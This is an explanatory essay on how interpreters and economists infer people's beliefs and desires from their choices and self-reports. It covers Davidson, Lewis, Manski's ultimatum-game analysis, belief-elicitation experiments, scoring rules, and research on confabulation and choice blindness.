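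prob(s) × des(s) + prob(not-s) × des(not-s) = 0

Suppose "It will stay dry tomorrow" has a value of 1 for her and rain has a value of −3. Weighted by their probabilities, the two values cancel out only if she thinks dry weather is three times as likely as rain, which makes its probability 75 per cent. Dry weather would be only mildly good news because she already expects it.

The interpreter starts with the order of Ana's preferences and has to work out the numbers from it. Suppose she likes two sentences equally and prefers both to a logical truth, but would rather the first be false than the second be false. The equation implies that she thinks the first is less likely. If we assume she has enough sentences to compare, many comparisons like this produce a scale of probability and then one of value.

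To make these comparisons, the interpreter has to know which of her words means "not". A sentence and its negation can't both be better than a logical truth. Davidson shows that if a word joining two sentences always produces a certain pattern of preferences based on this rule, it must mean "not both". Logicians can define "not", "and" and "or" from "not both", so the interpreter can then work out the rest of her elementary logic.

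Even for a perfectly rational speaker, these preferences need not fix beliefs exactly. In the weather example, we can multiply the probability of each sentence by 1 + des/5 and divide its value by the same number. On the new figures, Ana thinks dry weather 90 per cent likely and gives rain a value of −7.5. Her preferences stay in the same order as long as no sentence originally had a value of −5 or lower. Davidson thought this looseness appropriate because he expected a similar looseness in interpreting language, which he compared to the choice between weighing things in grams and in ounces. But an object's weight is the same in either unit, whereas the two sets of figures differ about how well informed Ana is. If the true chance of dry weather is 75 per cent, she is well informed on the original figures and overconfident on the new ones.

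Once the interpreter has worked out the probabilities, they look for what causes them to change. If Ana becomes confident of "The coffee is ready" when the coffee is ready, and loses confidence when it isn't, the interpreter provisionally takes the sentence to be true just when the coffee is ready. Words for things that nobody can directly observe get their meanings from what she treats as evidence for those things. Davidson wanted to show how belief, desire and meaning depend on one another, and that someone could in principle work out all three together. He didn't claim that people really come to understand one another this way.

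### The principle of charity

The coffee example works only if Ana is usually right about the coffee. W.V.O. Quine had advised translators that an assertion that seems startlingly false probably reflects a hidden difference of language. In *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, Ludwig explains that Davidson turned this advice into a condition on interpreting anyone. The interpreter must assume that the speaker is largely rational and that most of her beliefs are true, as the interpreter judges rationality and truth. Davidson later called the assumption of rationality the principle of coherence and the assumption of truth the principle of correspondence. With these assumptions about what the speaker believes, the interpreter can work out what her words mean. For example, Ana's neighbour assumes that she can see the mist as well as he can, and concludes that she counts mist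 as rain.

The argument for charity is that a person can't have one belief without having many related ones. In Ludwig's example, we would not say that someone believes there is a gun in the desk drawer unless we thought she also believed that guns fire bullets and that drawers open. If she were wrong about nearly all of that, we would no longer have reason to think her belief was about a gun.

Some psychologists have argued that experiments show people to be much less rational than this. In one task, subjects see four cards marked E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. Only E and 4 can show the rule to be false, but many people turn over E and 5. Ludwig replies that they may have understood the rule differently. A card sharp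 who says "If it has this mark on the back, it's an ace" usually implies that all the aces have the mark, and someone who understood the rule that way would have good reason to turn over the 5. But they should also turn over the 4, and Ludwig attributes their failure to do so partly to inattention. So a charitable interpretation of what subjects took the rule to mean removes some of the apparent error but not all of it, and the interpreter has to decide how much of the error to explain that way.

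Davidson's theory relies on charity about desires more heavily than these examples suggest. If every value in Jeffrey's equation is multiplied by −1, the equation still holds and all the probabilities stay the same. So an interpreter who got the evidence backwards, and thought Ana preferred true the sentences she would rather have false, would find her just as orderly as before. This is an exception to Davidson's claim that the theory will yield nothing intelligible if the interpreter's way of telling what someone prefers true is wrong, though the claim may hold for most other wrong methods. Her saying "I hate getting wet" wouldn't expose the mistake either, because the interpreter could keep her sentence true by supposing that "hate" is her word for love. To reject this reversed account, the interpreter has to assume that Ana wants roughly what other people want.

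### Lewis's constraints

In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) stated the whole problem more explicitly. He imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how he moves, what he is made of, his history, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. From this we have to work out his beliefs and desires as we would put them, his beliefs and desires as he would put them, and what his sentences mean. Lewis is asking how the physical facts determine these other facts, not how anyone could discover them in practice. He assumes that two physically identical Karls could not differ in mind or meaning.

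The constraints come from what he calls our common-sense theory of persons:

- Charity: Karl believes and wants what he ought to, in our opinion, allowing for the life he has had.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: his attitudes to speech make him party to a convention of speaking truly in his language.
- Generativity: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the truth conditions of his sentences.
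- Manifestation: what he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes.
- The Triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we put them in his language or in ours.

Lewis considers several ways of applying them. Method 1 borrows from Davidson's earlier work. We begin by supposing that Karl believes and wants roughly what we would. We set aside what he says when he seems to have a reason to deceive, and take his other statements to show which sentences he believes. Then we look for meanings that make most of those beliefs true and the rules of his language fairly simple. We use the rest of his behaviour only after that, to revise the desires we attributed to him. If the revised desires give him reasons to deceive that we hadn't noticed, we go back and sort his statements again.

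In Method 2, which Lewis was inclined to prefer, we first work out Karl's beliefs and desires from everything he does and the evidence he has met in his life, using Rationalization and Charity. At this stage, we treat his speech as just more behaviour to explain. We then look at his attitudes about speech and choose meanings for his words on which he and the people he talks to are following a convention of truthfulness. Finally, we work out how he would express his own beliefs and desires.

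Method 2 treats talk as only more behaviour, and still produces an account of what the talk means. But to establish that one of Karl's words means that a lion is present, Lewis must first establish that Karl wants to avoid saying it unless there is a lion, believes that the others want the same, and has beliefs about what they expect of him, all before we understand anything he says. Davidson thought that we can generally find out exactly what someone believes or wants only by interpreting his speech. Lewis could answer that he is asking what fixes Karl's attitudes, not how we would discover them, and that the physical facts include everything inside Karl's head. That is a fair answer to his own question, but anyone who has only Karl's conduct to go on can use Method 2 for simple wants, such as wanting to stay dry, and will need his words for the complicated ones.

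### Reading beliefs and desires off speech

The Manifestation Principle comes closest to the ordinary view that people's statements show what they think. It makes an exception when Karl has a special reason for deception or secrecy, and we can't tell when that applies unless we know something about what he wants. Suppose Karl tells his neighbours that the mushrooms in a certain wood are poisonous. His statement shows what he believes if he wants to keep them safe, but it may not if he wants the mushrooms for himself. Using Method 1, we would begin by assuming that he has decent motives and taking him at his word. If he later picked the mushrooms and ate them, we would revise our view of his desires and stop treating the warning as evidence of his belief. Lewis hoped that this process would stabilize after a few rounds, but he did not prove that it must.

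He rather thinks there should be a matching principle for desires, but says in a parenthesis that he doesn't quite see how to state one. He doesn't explain the difficulty, but part of it is probably that people express beliefs and desires differently. Someone who believes that it is raining can say "It's raining". Someone who wants rain can't express the desire that way, but he can say "I want it to rain", which is a statement about himself. If Karl sincerely says this, we can infer from the Manifestation Principle that he believes he wants rain. To conclude that he does want it, we also have to assume that he is right about his own wants, and none of the six constraints directly includes that assumption. Charity gives some support because it favours true beliefs generally, but it applies just as much to Karl's other beliefs, such as where he left his keys.

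Requests such as "Please close the window" don't depend on Karl's beliefs about himself. But people usually make requests to get someone else to act, so the speaker's other aims affect what he asks for. A guest who asks for the small apple may want the host to think well of him. So the exception for deception, which is minor for beliefs, could cover a large share of what people say about their wants.

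Charity also gives less help with desires than with beliefs. Lewis proposes that Karl should share with us some underlying method of learning from evidence and some basic values. We can check a belief against the evidence Karl has had, but Lewis allows that upbringing can change a person's basic values too, and that Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel. If Karl says he likes it, our own disgust is a poor reason to doubt him.

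In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett recommended that scientists treat what a subject says about her own mind as readers treat a novel, so that they can use it without having to believe it. A novel's text settles what is true in the story, and the subject's reports settle how things seem to her, but they leave open whether anything in her brain corresponds to what she describes. If Ana says that she took the umbrella because of the forecast, her remark is evidence that this is how it seems to her, and researchers can investigate separately whether the forecast had any effect. Dennett accepted that this method still requires interpretation, because researchers have to treat Ana as a rational speaker before they can turn the noises she makes into a text.

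The philosopher Alvin Goldman objected that scientists are not that neutral, and research on blindsight seems to support him. People with this condition have damage to the visual part of the brain and say they see nothing in part of their field of view, but when pressed to guess what is there, they do much better than chance. Researchers find this remarkable because they believe the patients who say they see nothing. The researchers' trust is reasonable, since the brain damage is a separate reason to expect blindness. Someone who hears Ana explain why she took her umbrella seldom has comparable evidence for checking her explanation, so Dennett's caution seems more appropriate for reasons and wants than for sight.

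### Whether two perfect interpretations are possible

Lewis distinguishes three ways in which the facts might fail to settle what Karl thinks and means. In the mildest, the facts settle when each of his sentences is true but not what its parts mean. Lewis concedes that this happens, and cites Quine's examples. In the best known, a speaker says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", and with suitable adjustments to the rest of the language, each translation fits everything the speaker would ever say. The choice between them makes no practical difference to a cook asked for gavagai stew. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

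Quine also thought that translations of whole sentences could conflict when the sentences are far from anything observable. If he was right, this matters more for self-reports, because "I want people to respect me" is much further from observation than a remark about a rabbit.

In the second kind, no interpretation satisfies all the constraints, and different compromises give different results. Lewis mentions the confused desires of a compulsive thief. Suppose the thief says after every theft that he wishes he didn't steal. We can say that he wants to steal and is lying or mistaken about himself, which gives him good reasons for the thefts but makes his statements false. Or we can say that he wants to stop and keeps failing, which makes his statements true but his conduct irrational. Rationalization favours the first account and Truthfulness the second. Lewis does not say how much weight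 each should have.

The third kind would be two interpretations that satisfied every constraint perfectly but disagreed about Karl's beliefs, his desires or when his sentences are true. Lewis rejects this possibility. His credo is that if you prove to him that the known constraints allow it, "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints".

The constraints rule out the strange accounts in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. Rationalization rules out an Ana who acts without regard to her wants and an Ana who always does the opposite of what she wants, because her wants in either case wouldn't give her good reasons for what she does. It doesn't rule out an Ana who wants only to do whatever she does, since she is a perfect maximiser. Charity rules her out, because we don't have basic values like that and have no reason to think she does.

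That doesn't refute the theorem, which is only that conduct is not enough without assumptions, and Lewis has supplied six. No example could refute the credo either, since Lewis would take each new pair of perfect interpretations as a sign that a seventh constraint was missing. He also thinks that the common-sense theory of persons defines what "belief" and "desire" mean, so someone who drops its principles is no longer talking about beliefs and desires. Armstrong similarly treats his normative assumptions as part of the definition of what a person wants. The two disagree mainly about whether common sense contains enough to pick out one answer, and neither has shown whether it does.

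The credo also leaves out the cases that cause most trouble in practice, because it covers only interpretations that fit perfectly. Real people make mistakes, break resolutions and say things they don't mean, so no interpretation fits them perfectly. Their cases are like the thief's, where Lewis admits that the answer may be indeterminate.

Lewis later changed the question, which helps with some of them. In postscripts to the article, published in *Philosophical Papers* (1983), he says that we should find the scheme that best interprets Karl's whole kind, normally human beings, and then apply it to him. He compares Karl to a defective pocket calculator. If a hardware state stores a particular number in calculators of that model, it stores that number in the defective one too, even if the fault stops it from having its usual effects. So Karl could want fame and never act like it, because he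 is in the state that leads most people to seek fame. On this view, one person could always act and speak against his wants, but a whole species could not.

We would have to find out whether the thief is in the state that makes other people avoid stealing. But several equally good schemes for interpreting human beings might conflict over his attitudes. Lewis says those attitudes are then indeterminate to the extent that the schemes conflict. If they conflict over whether the thief wants to stop stealing, asking him again won't settle it, because there is no definite fact for him to report.

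## Adding reported beliefs to data on choices

Economists usually try to solve an easier problem than Lewis's. They assume that a person understands the choice in front of her and maximises expected utility, and they ask only which beliefs and wants led her to choose as she did. Even then, we often can't work out the answer from her choices alone. If we also knew what she believed, a single choice might be enough to show what she wants, and one way to find out what she believes is to ask her.

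### Twelve dollars to divide

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way. If not, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as a sign that many people care about fairness. But Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, points out that someone who cares only about money would also offer half if he expected the responder to refuse anything less.

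Manski imagines two kinds of proposer deciding how to divide 12 dollars with a responder. A selfish proposer maximises his own expected earnings. A fair one cares equally about both players, which Manski represents as maximising the expected product of their earnings. Either kind may hold any of three beliefs about the chance that the responder will accept an offer of c dollars.

| Belief about the chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer offers | Fair proposer offers |
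|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: rises from 1/2 at $0 to 1 at $6 | $3 | $6 |
| Middling: c/(12 − c), reaching 1 at $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Pessimistic: c/12, reaching 1 only at $12 | $6 | $8 |

A selfish optimist thinks an offer of 3 dollars has a 75 per cent chance of being accepted, so he expects it to earn him 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 dollars on average, more than the 6 he is sure he would get from an even split. A selfish pessimist gives the same offer a 25 per cent chance, so he expects an average of only 2.25 dollars from it, compared with 3 from an even split. A fair pessimist offers more than half because he doubts that the responder will accept anything less.

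Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those four are selfish. If we began by thinking all six equally likely, we would learn nothing from an even split about whether the proposer is fair. Suppose he also tells us truthfully what he believes. If he is optimistic, he must be fair, because a selfish optimist would have offered 3. If he is pessimistic, he must be selfish. If his belief is the middling one, we still can't tell whether he is fair.

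Economists say that data identify something if the data and stated assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. Here the offer and the report together identify what an optimist or a pessimist wants. A less reliable report would still help. If proposers name their true belief 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two 10 per cent of the time, an even split from a man who calls himself optimistic raises the probability that he is fair from 50 to 82 per cent.

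We could also find out what the man with the middling belief wants by changing the game. If the responder has to take whatever is offered, the man's belief about acceptance no longer matters. A selfish proposer would then give nothing, and a fair one would still give 6 dollars. But this assumes that the man wants the same things in both games.

The example works neatly because Manski allows only two sets of wants. Suppose we add a selfish proposer who dislikes risk and values money by its square root, so 4 dollars are worth only twice as much to him as 1. If he is optimistic, his best offer is exactly 6 dollars. An even split from an optimist could then come from fairness or caution, and knowing his belief wouldn't show which.

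### The case for asking

Economists were slow to ask people what they expected. Manski (2017) recalls in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations* that students learned that a good economist "believes what people do, not what they say". Researchers usually assumed rational expectations instead, meaning that people know the true odds of whatever is uncertain to them. Under that assumption, researchers only had to work out what people wanted.

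Researchers who wrongly assume that people know what they stand to gain from a choice can draw badly wrong conclusions about what those people want. Suppose that college raises the earnings of able students much more than those of other students, but that students ignore their own ability when they estimate what they would gain. Able students will then be no keener on college than anyone else, and a researcher who assumes they know their likely gains may conclude that they don't care about money. Manski showed this with a simple model in 1993. He doubts that young people know the true returns to education, since labour economists still disagree about them. Three studies of students' choices, including one that Manski co-wrote, each made a different assumption about what students expected.

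Manski prefers to ask for beliefs as percentages because people understand verbal answers differently. The US General Social Survey asks people whether they are very likely, fairly likely, not too likely or not at all likely to lose their job. Two people who answer "fairly likely" may have different chances in mind, so the researcher has to work out what they mean before learning what they believe. Percentages are easier to compare, though people round them, and some may have no precise probability in mind. Manski suggests letting them give a range. This can produce partial identification, in which the data narrow the possibilities without leaving only one. For example, if a proposer offers half and can rule out only the pessimistic belief, he is either fair or selfish with the middling belief.

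### What Dutch proposers expected

Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring inequity aversion in a heterogeneous population using experimental decisions*, tried this approach on a broad sample of the Dutch public. In March 2004, members of an internet panel played for 10 euros, and the researchers analysed the choices of 377 ultimatum proposers. A proposer could offer 45 or 55 per cent of the money but not half. After choosing, the proposers estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each possible offer. They received no payment for accuracy.

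More than nine in ten proposers offered 45 or 55 per cent. The researchers used these offers, the reported beliefs and the responders' decisions to estimate how much people disliked having more or less than the other player. They made a second set of estimates by assuming that every proposer knew how often responders really accepted each offer. They then used both sets to predict the choices of about 260 other people, who played a version in which the responder couldn't refuse. Of these people, 7 per cent gave nothing. The estimates based on reported beliefs had predicted 7 per cent, and those based on assumed beliefs had predicted 67 per cent.

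The difference probably arose because proposers underestimated how much more often responders would accept near-even offers than low ones. Responders accepted an offer of 30 per cent only about a third of the time, but accepted 45 per cent more than nine times in ten. Anyone who knew this would have a selfish reason to offer 45 per cent, so the estimates that assumed proposers knew it made them look selfish. Proposers expected acceptance to rise much less steeply with the size of the offer, so self-interest explained less of their generosity.

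This is good evidence that the reports contained real information about beliefs, because the researchers made their estimates without using the choices they were predicting. It also counts against caution as the main reason for the near-even offers. Three-quarters of these people gave 45 or 55 per cent when they couldn't be refused, whereas a selfish person, however cautious, would have given nothing because there was no risk.

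The researchers also used their estimates to simulate how four groups of men without paid work would play the ultimatum game. All four mostly made near-even offers. The young and highly educated men seemed to do so because they expected responders to refuse lower offers, and the older and less educated men because they disliked inequality.

The reports were far from perfect measurements. Some proposers estimated how many people would accept each offer, and others how many would reject it. Those asked about acceptance expected fewer people to accept than the answers about rejection implied. Bellemare and colleagues assumed that the two wordings had pushed answers equally far in opposite directions from the beliefs people acted on. This assumption can't be tested with the reports alone. The researchers also allowed for a connection between people's wants and beliefs, since optimists might want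 different things from pessimists.

### Contraception and universities

About a quarter of married women of childbearing age in sub-Saharan Africa say they don't want a pregnancy but use no contraception. They may think they are unlikely to conceive, dislike the available methods or have a partner who objects. In 2008, Adeline Delavande combined women's reported beliefs with their choices of contraceptive, but 97 of the 100 women in her analysis already used modern contraception, so her data could show little about why other women use none.

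For *Subjective expectations and demand for contraception* (2025), Miller, de Paula and Valente recruited 651 women in southern Mozambique who lived with a partner and said they didn't want a child in the next two years. The women practised expressing chances by placing up to 20 dried beans on a grid. They then estimated the chances of pregnancy, side effects, a partner's approval and other outcomes if they used no contraception and if they used each method they knew.

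Four in ten of the women underestimated the risk of pregnancy without contraception, and most underestimated how well hormonal methods work. The researchers combined these beliefs with the women's choices to estimate how much each outcome mattered to them, and so how they would respond to changes. Correcting the beliefs of women who underestimated the risk of pregnancy would raise their contraceptive use by 6.7 percentage points. Correcting beliefs about how well the methods work would make almost no difference, although those beliefs were often further from the truth. Removing every cost and supply problem would raise use among all the women by only 1.1 points, whereas certainty of a partner's approval would raise it by 7.5 points.

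At the end of the interview, the researchers told the women that 17 out of 20 sexually active women who use no contraception become pregnant within a year. Those who had estimated their own risk below that figure raised their estimate by 23.5 percentage points on average, and the share who intended to use contraception rose by 4.4 points. The model had predicted that such a change in belief would raise actual use by 4.8 points.

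The two figures are very close, but one measures use and the other measures intentions, which the women might not carry out. The women might also have given the answers they thought the interviewer wanted, though a statistical test found no sign of this. Those who had put their risk above 17 in 20 lowered it after hearing the figure, but didn't become less likely to say they would use contraception. That is welcome for public health, but it suggests that intentions don't simply follow beliefs about risk. The study also selected women by what they said they wanted, which is another kind of self-report. Miller and colleagues note that two women with the same underlying wish for children might answer differently if one expected contraception to cost her more, so the study may have missed some of the women with the strongest reasons to avoid contraception.

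A student who turns down a university with well-paid graduates may not care much about money, may not expect to earn more by going there, or may be unable to afford it. To distinguish these explanations, Delavande and Zafar (2019), in *University Choice*, asked 2,149 students in Pakistan what they expected from different universities, and which they would choose with and without financial constraints. They found that expected earnings mattered little, and that other things, such as a university's ideology, mattered more. But the choices were also answers to questions, and people don't always do what they say they would.

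### What the estimates assume

All these estimates assume that people choose whatever has the highest expected utility for them, apart from random slips. They also assume that people honestly report the beliefs they act on, with errors that are small or follow a known pattern. None of the studies tests whether people maximise expected utility, so Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror-image accounts would fit the offers just as well, even if everyone reported their beliefs accurately.

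Within these assumptions, researchers can still learn a great deal from reports. *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022) reviews research that combines them with detailed models of how people make decisions. In one example, researchers want to know how patient people are but don't know what pensions they expect. Someone who saves little for retirement may care little about the future or may expect a generous pension, and asking about the pension makes it easier to tell which. But her answer describes only what she expects now. If the government changed the pension rules, she would presumably revise her expectations, and a researcher who wanted to predict her saving would need to know how.

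Other economists have tried to do without reports. An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, prove that repeated choices can sometimes identify both beliefs and wants. One of their methods applies when people make a finite series of decisions. As the end approaches, the later consequences of each choice change, so researchers can infer what people expect those consequences to be from how their choices shift over time. The proof assumes that people's beliefs stay the same, and that the researcher already knows how heavily they discount the future and how their passing whims are distributed.

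Reynaert, Xu and Zhao (2025), in *Estimating Choice Models with Unobserved Expectations over Attributes*, allow people to use different information but assume that everyone makes the best forecast their information permits. Applying this to car buyers, they found that most seemed to predict fuel costs from either the car's efficiency or its fuel type, and rarely from both. Earlier estimates assumed that buyers knew the full costs, and overstated how much buyers cared about those costs.

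These methods are useful for historical data, because researchers can't go back and ask people what they believed. They don't contradict Manski, who never denied that choices can identify wants if we assume enough about beliefs. A researcher has to decide which assumption is easier to defend. In a study of car buyers, for example, the choice may be between assuming that buyers make the best use of what they know and assuming that they can say roughly what they expect to spend on fuel. The second assumption is safer only when people have thought about the question, and most buyers may not have estimated their fuel costs before an interviewer asks.

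### When money is worth more in some outcomes

Researchers who don't trust what people say about their beliefs could infer those beliefs from bets. Davidson and his colleagues did this at Stanford with a die marked with nonsense syllables such as ZOJ. The method worked partly because people had no reason beyond the bet to care which syllable came up. Bets on rain, illness or losing a job are harder to interpret, because people already care about these events, which can also change how much they need money.

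Suppose Ana is indifferent between a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays £1 if it stays dry. If an extra pound is worth the same to her in any weather, she must think rain and dry weather equally likely. But perhaps she takes taxis when it rains and runs short of cash, so that an extra pound is worth twice as much to her on a wet day. If p is the probability she gives to rain, her indifference then means that

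p × 2 = (1 − p) × 1

so p is only one third. Economists call this state-dependent utility, because the value of a payment depends on which state of the world occurs.

Offering Ana more bets on the weather won't show which account of her is right. Her ranking of bets depends only on the probability of each outcome multiplied by the value of money to her in that outcome. If we double the value of money in the rain and halve the odds of rain, her ranking stays the same. The two accounts therefore imply the same choices about every bet on the weather, but they differ on whether she expects a dry day.

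To decide between them, we would need to know how she compares an extra pound on a wet day with an extra pound on a dry one, leaving aside how likely each day is. Nobody can offer her that choice, because she can't choose the weather. We might watch what she spends on holidays in wet and dry places, but we would have to assume that money matters to her there as it does at home. A complete solution therefore has to use preferences that go beyond choices, such as how she would rank the two situations if she imagined each as certain. We would normally learn about those preferences by asking her, so economists may need to rely on what people say to interpret bets, even though they like bets because they don't depend on what people say.

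### Paying people to be accurate

Another approach is to ask people for their beliefs and pay them according to how accurate they turn out to be. Caplin (2016), in *Economic Data Engineering*, traces experimental work of this kind back to a 1950 paper by Brier on weather forecasting. A common method is the quadratic scoring rule. Suppose Ana says that the probability of rain is q. The experimenter pays her

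£10 × (1 − (1 − q)²) if it rains, and £10 × (1 − q²) if it doesn't.

If she thinks the probability is p, her average payment changes at a rate of 20 × (p − q) as she raises her reported probability, q. The payment rises with q while q is below p and falls once q is above p, so she earns the most on average by reporting p, her true belief.

But she may care about more than the average. If she thinks rain is 80 per cent likely and says so, she will get £9.60 if it rains and £3.60 if it doesn't, for an average of £8.40. If she says 50 per cent, she will get £7.50 whatever happens. Someone who dislikes risk will be tempted to move towards 50 per cent. If she valued money by its square root, like the cautious proposer, she would do best to say about 74 per cent. An experimenter who knew her attitude to risk could correct for this, but that attitude may be one of the preferences the experimenter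 hopes to learn.

In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui (2013) proposed paying people in chances of winning a fixed prize. With the numbers above, if Ana reports honestly, she has a 96 per cent chance of the prize if it rains and a 36 per cent chance if it doesn't, or 84 per cent overall. She either wins the prize or doesn't, so if she wants it, she should maximize her overall chance, however she feels about risk. The rule assumes that she can combine the two chances correctly and cares only about the result. It also doesn't solve the problem of state-dependent utility, because the prize may be worth more to her on a wet day.

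Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether this rule makes people honest. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a red urn had been selected rather than a blue one, for example 8 in 10, and then asked them how likely it was, so the correct answer was the number they had been told. One group of 60 could see exactly how each answer would affect their chances of winning 8 dollars. When the correct answer was not 50 per cent, they answered wrongly 53 per cent of the time, and their errors tended towards 50. Another 60 students knew only that an honest answer gave them the best chance of winning, and they were wrong 20 per cent of the time.

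Knowing the incentives therefore made people less accurate. A student who says 70 per cent instead of 80 lowers her overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, but raises her chance from 36 to 51 per cent if the blue urn is the right one. Some students may have liked that protection, and others may have been unable to combine the two chances. A calculator that combined them reduced the error rate to 40 per cent, so difficulty with the arithmetic was probably only part of the problem. The students' attitudes to risk, which the experimenters measured separately, didn't predict who gave wrong answers. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the data and confirmed the pull towards 50 per cent in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*.

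Errors like these can make a difference in beliefs look like a difference in wants. In 2007, Niederle and Vesterlund found that men were more likely than equally successful women to enter a competition in adding numbers, partly because they were more confident of winning. Danz and colleagues repeated the study online with 142 students. Among those who didn't see the detailed incentives for reporting their beliefs, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women did. Men were also 26 points more likely to enter the competition, and this gap fell to 15 points once the researchers took confidence into account. Among those who did see the incentives, men and women reported similar confidence, and taking it into account didn't reduce the gap. A researcher who had only the second group's reports would conclude that confidence played no part and that men liked competing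 more. The groups were small, but the first group's result matches the original study.

It isn't clear that paying people for accurate reports is worthwhile. Danz and colleagues cite several studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones, while Bellemare and colleagues cite others that found no significant difference. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon recently compared complicated payment rules with simple unpaid questions. Their results suggest that the theoretical advantages of the payment rules don't always produce better data. In the urn experiment, students did best when they knew only that honesty gave them the best chance of the prize. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about recommending this, because participants then have to trust the experimenter about how the payment works.

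## Experiments that ask people to explain or revise their choices

Economists who combine choices with reported beliefs still have to infer what people want, and usually assume that people choose without systematic error. Asking people why they made a choice could also show which belief and desire lay behind it, and asking whether they would make it again on reflection could show whether it was a mistake. Researchers have asked both questions in experiments where people had little reason to lie.

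### Sincere reasons that turn out to be false

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust what people say about their own minds. Praetorius and Duncan (1986), in *Verbal Reports in Psychological Investigations*, report that Wilhelm Wundt's pioneering laboratory published data only from observers who had practised describing their experience at least 10,000 times. Observers still disagreed, especially when they worked for different experimenters, and the behaviourists largely gave up such reports. Interest revived in the 1960s and 1970s, partly because computer scientists who wanted to simulate human problem-solving found it useful to ask people how they solved problems.

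Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one experiment, they asked shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone said no when asked directly whether it might have mattered. Psychologists call a sincere but false account of one's own reasons confabulation. Nisbett and Wilson thought people produce these accounts much as an onlooker would, by drawing on common ideas about why anyone would do such a thing.

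The shoppers may have been less mistaken than this suggests. In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out that someone who examines the stockings from left to right, and switches to each new pair unless it seems worse, will tend to end up with the last one. She is comparing quality, and position affects only the order in which she compares the pairs. "This pair seemed the best" would then be a fair description of what she was doing, even though it doesn't explain why she ended up with that pair.

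Praetorius and Duncan object to the broader conclusion that people's reports about their own minds are unreliable. An experiment is impossible unless the experimenter assumes that the subjects understand the task and can describe the situation correctly. Nisbett and Wilson, for example, had to accept that the shoppers meant what they said when they called one pair the best. This is a good reply to anyone who distrusts all reports, but it doesn't show that reports of reasons are reliable, since a shopper can know which pair she prefers without knowing why.

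Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) got people to explain choices they had never made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually explained why they had preferred the face in front of them, and some mentioned features that only this face had, such as earrings. Their explanations were about as detailed and confident as the ones they gave for their real choices.

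The researchers called this choice blindness. In 2010 they found it again in a supermarket, where 180 shoppers tasted pairs of jams and smelled pairs of teas, and noticed no more than a third of the swaps. But in 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues reported that people noticed 80 per cent of the swaps when an interviewer first guided them through how they had made their choice, compared with 33 per cent without the interview. The interview may have improved people's knowledge of their reasons, or just given them longer to memorise the face.

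The experiment shows that people can fluently and confidently explain a choice they didn't make, so fluency and confidence are poor evidence that an explanation is true. But it doesn't show that people's explanations of their real choices are false, because someone who has forgotten which face she chose can only describe what is attractive about the one she is holding.

We can also infer little about a person's goal from a false reason they give. A shopper who is wrong about why she chose a pair of stockings may still have wanted good ones, and since the pairs were identical, any choice would have served that goal equally well. A 2012 study by Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg is more troubling because it concerned what people value. The researchers secretly reversed two of the moral statements in a questionnaire that 160 people had just filled in. When they went through the answers with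 them, 69 per cent of the people accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it. Some may have held no firm view to begin with, in which case even their original answers were a poor guide to what they valued.

### When people do know what mattered to them

Experiments like these are designed to find influences that people miss, so they can't show how often people are right. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured this for choices between options with several features. In each of three studies, they analysed data from about 240 people, who had each made 100 choices, either between homes to rent or between films. A table described each option by nine features, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, people rated how much each feature had mattered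 to them. The researchers compared these ratings with weights calculated from the choices.

A weight says how much a feature counts towards an option's total score. Suppose a man gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality 0.20, and rates each home from 0 to 1 on both. A large home with a poor kitchen might score

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.715

and a smaller one with a perfect kitchen

0.75 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 1.0 = 0.50

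so he takes the large one. After 100 such choices, a computer can estimate his weights without asking him anything. The computer also has to allow for short cuts, such as looking at only one feature or counting every feature that matters equally. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone used the full calculation, but only 40 per cent of the people in these studies did. Morris and colleagues think the older studies therefore made people seem more ignorant of themselves than they were.

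The reported and calculated weights matched closely. The average correlation (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation) was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had used a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding these people lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were less good at saying which short cuts they had used. Between 35 and 47 per cent got all of them right, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

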